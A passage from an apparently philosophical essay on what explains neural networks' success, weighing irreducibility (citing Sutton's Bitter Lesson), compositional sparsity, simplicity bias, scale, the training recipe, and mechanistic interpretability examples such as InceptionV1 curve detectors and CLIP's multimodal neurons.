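The proof that no affine function can compute exclusive-or is an explanation of this kind. Non-linearity explains why a class of networks can do things that no linear model can, but not why one non-linear network succeeds and another fails.

The defender can then say something similar about irreducibility, citing *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, only to lose to general methods that use more computation. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition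 and computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because the world is, and that we should build only methods that can find and capture this complexity. On this view, networks succeeded where hand-written rules failed because networks had room for complexity that nobody could write down.

This is partly right, because no short rulebook can hold millions of unrelated facts. The world's incompressibility therefore helps explain why one method beats another.

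But Sutton's own examples show that the winners didn't have to be irreducible. A chess program searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then picks the move with the best outcome. In speech recognition, the early winners were hidden Markov models, which keep a probability for each possible state of the speech, such as which sound the speaker is making. Apart from rescaling, each update multiplies the list of probabilities by a matrix. These methods made good use of computation or data, and we can explain how they work step by step.

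A network's capacity for complexity also doesn't explain why its predictions are right. Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that a universal approximator can fit the same data and still give any prediction we like.

### Structure in the task

A rival explanation is that networks succeed because the tasks can be divided into simple steps. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this property compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs has it if we can build the function from smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of smaller functions is at most a polynomial in d. Deep networks can then need far fewer weights by following the same steps. In a simple version of the theory, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε⁻ᵈ weights to get within an error of ε, while a suitable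 deep network needs about dε⁻². With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, and leaving out constants, that is ten billion weights compared with 1,000.

On its own, this explanation fails the comparison test too. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can compute in reasonable time is compositionally sparse, because we can translate the computation into a circuit of simple gates. These functions include SHA-256, so compositional sparsity can't separate tasks that networks learn from tasks they don't.

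Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity isn't sufficient for a function to be efficiently learnable from examples. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then no efficient method can learn every compositionally sparse function this way. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) likewise separates whether a compositional solution exists from whether training will reach it, and finds that training does so only in a narrow range of widths and depths.

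A better version of the explanation is that training can find the steps in some tasks but not in others. We can test this by changing how many of the steps the data includes, as researchers did when they supplied the intermediate steps of a parity. Danhofer and colleagues show that, in principle, the same approach works for any efficiently computable function, so a network could learn even SHA-256 if it had data for every step. Access to the steps makes the difference, since supplying them doesn't change the function's irreducibility.

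Other interventions could test the idea on ordinary tasks. Danhofer and colleagues think convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, succeed mainly because each neuron looks at a small patch of the picture, rather than because the network reuses the same weights everywhere. If so, a network that keeps the patches but not the shared weights should keep much of the advantage. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way should remove the advantage, even though the pictures would still contain the same information. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) suggests that training a network on several tasks at once forces it to find the steps they share. We could compare this with training on tasks that share no steps.

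It is less clear why real tasks should have steps that training can find. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) quotes supporters of the theory, who had earlier admitted that it didn't explain this and conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex imposes compositional structure, which language then reflects. The paper also gives a counterexample: the path of an object pulled by the gravity of many other masses depends on many inputs at once.

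I don't find the counterexample to compositional sparsity convincing. The path depends on all the masses, but the force between any two depends only on those two. With ten masses there are 45 pairs, and a computer can add up their forces, move each mass a tiny distance and repeat. A better objection to compositional sparsity is that it rules out so little.

### The learner's bias and its size

Another rival explanation is that networks prefer simple functions. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference, the network generalised worse on simple targets.

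Mingard and colleagues also describe a more direct test in a 2023 version of their paper. They limited the complexity of the functions the network could learn by discarding any result above a set level. When the limit was lower than the complexity of the target, the networks usually couldn't fit their training examples. All the learners made the fewest mistakes when the limit matched the target. As the limit rose above that, a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the data made steadily more mistakes, while the standard network did about as well as before. So a network needs access to functions as complex as its task, but access to more complex ones never helped in this experiment.

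This explanation also depends on the task. All learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target function, so a preference for simple functions helps only because the tasks we care about are simpler than most possible functions.

Scale, meaning more weights, data and computing, is a third candidate explanation. In the addition example that Krakauer and colleagues discuss, only the largest model got most of the sums right. But giving an untrained network more weights doesn't teach it to add, and a bigger network that memorises random labels is no better at labelling new pictures. To find out what scale contributes, we would have to vary the number of weights, the amount of data and the length of training separately.

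Scale could still be a good explanation even if we don't know how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about smoking and lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease through various chemicals, and each chemical accounts for only some of the cases. Smoking accounts for most of the cases, and people can prevent the disease by giving up smoking. Similarly, developers can improve a model by increasing scale without knowing which circuits will form. But scale mainly explains why training produced a better network, not how that network adds.

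### Explaining a network by its recipe

Perhaps we should explain a network by how it was made. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that we understand such a network best through its architecture, loss function, learning rule and data.

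Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network may have no compact description because the world has none. For example, no general principle would let us work out that a famous song is about red balloons. They doubt that neuroscience will find a compact description of the brain like the one physics has for gases. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

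Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set seems to leave out a lot that would improve a player's results. They attribute this partly to the enormous number of possible Go games.

The number of possible games can't be the whole reason, though. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows enormously as the heaps get larger, but the winning rule stays short. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the player should reduce the 3 to 1. Go may well have no such rule, but we can't infer that from the number of possible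 games.

The recipe does well on both tests as an explanation of why training produced a capable network. The learning rule accounts for the difference between an untrained network and a trained one. Networks trained on true labels and on random labels can have the same architecture, loss and learning rule, so the difference between them must come from the data. We can change any part of the recipe and see what happens, which is why Lillicrap and Kording consider it more useful than a list of weights.

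It is worse at explaining what a particular network does. Summers and Dinneen trained their networks with the same recipe, but pairs of them disagreed on about a tenth of the pictures because their starting weights were different. If the recipe also included the starting weights and the order of the examples, it would determine the network completely, but we would still have to repeat the training to get the network, as with AlphaZero.

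Lillicrap and Kording recommend the recipe only for now, and accept that someone may yet find a compact way to describe trained networks. In 2019 they wrote that even networks for recognising handwritten digits couldn't readily be put into a form people could read. Pearce and colleagues have since done much of this for small networks designed for the purpose.

### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a trained network the way biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts and how they fit together. Their main example is a circuit of neurons that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1. It spans five early layers and has about 50,000 weights. The first neurons respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. Later ones combine these responses to detect short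 lines, then lines and rough curves, and finally curves.

Chris Olah and colleagues, who found the circuit, used artificial pictures to test whether its neurons only recognised certain curved objects. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation, and it responded to pictures much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. But detecting curves is only a small part of recognising objects, and nobody has rebuilt the whole network this way.

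Kästner and Crook also reply to the objection that large networks have too many weights and non-linearities for anyone to explain. They say researchers don't need to study every weight, because the same patterns often recur, and that a fairly abstract description is enough for many purposes. Another objection is that networks can't be divided into parts. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts don't have to be neurons or layers. They think networks can be decomposed to different degrees, and that researchers will only find out how far by trying. These are good reasons not to give up in advance, though they don't show that the effort will succeed for large models.

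Another of their examples shows why we need both kinds of explanation. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain how the label misleads the model, and let us predict that other labels will too. The recipe explains why such neurons would form. Words in a picture are often related to the text that accompanies it online, so reading them would have helped the model during training.

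### What irreducibility would explain

If someone did establish that part of a network was irreducible, its incompressibility would explain why shorter substitutes lose accuracy. For the network that has memorised random labels of ten kinds, a standard result in information theory implies that a substitute storing half as many bits as the labels contain can get at most about 74% of them right, however well we design it. Something similar may happen to real networks. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 weights, but this could also be because the compression methods weren't good enough.

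Computational irreducibility would explain why we have to run a process to find out its exact result. If it applied to a language model writing a long text one token at a time, it would explain why nobody could predict the exact text. This would matter to anyone who wanted to check a model's behaviour without running it.

Neither property would explain why the network is good at its task. Suppose a program computes the centre column of rule 30 by running the rule. We might have to run the program to find the colour of the millionth cell, but we can already explain why its answer will be right. The program applies the correct rule the correct number of times.
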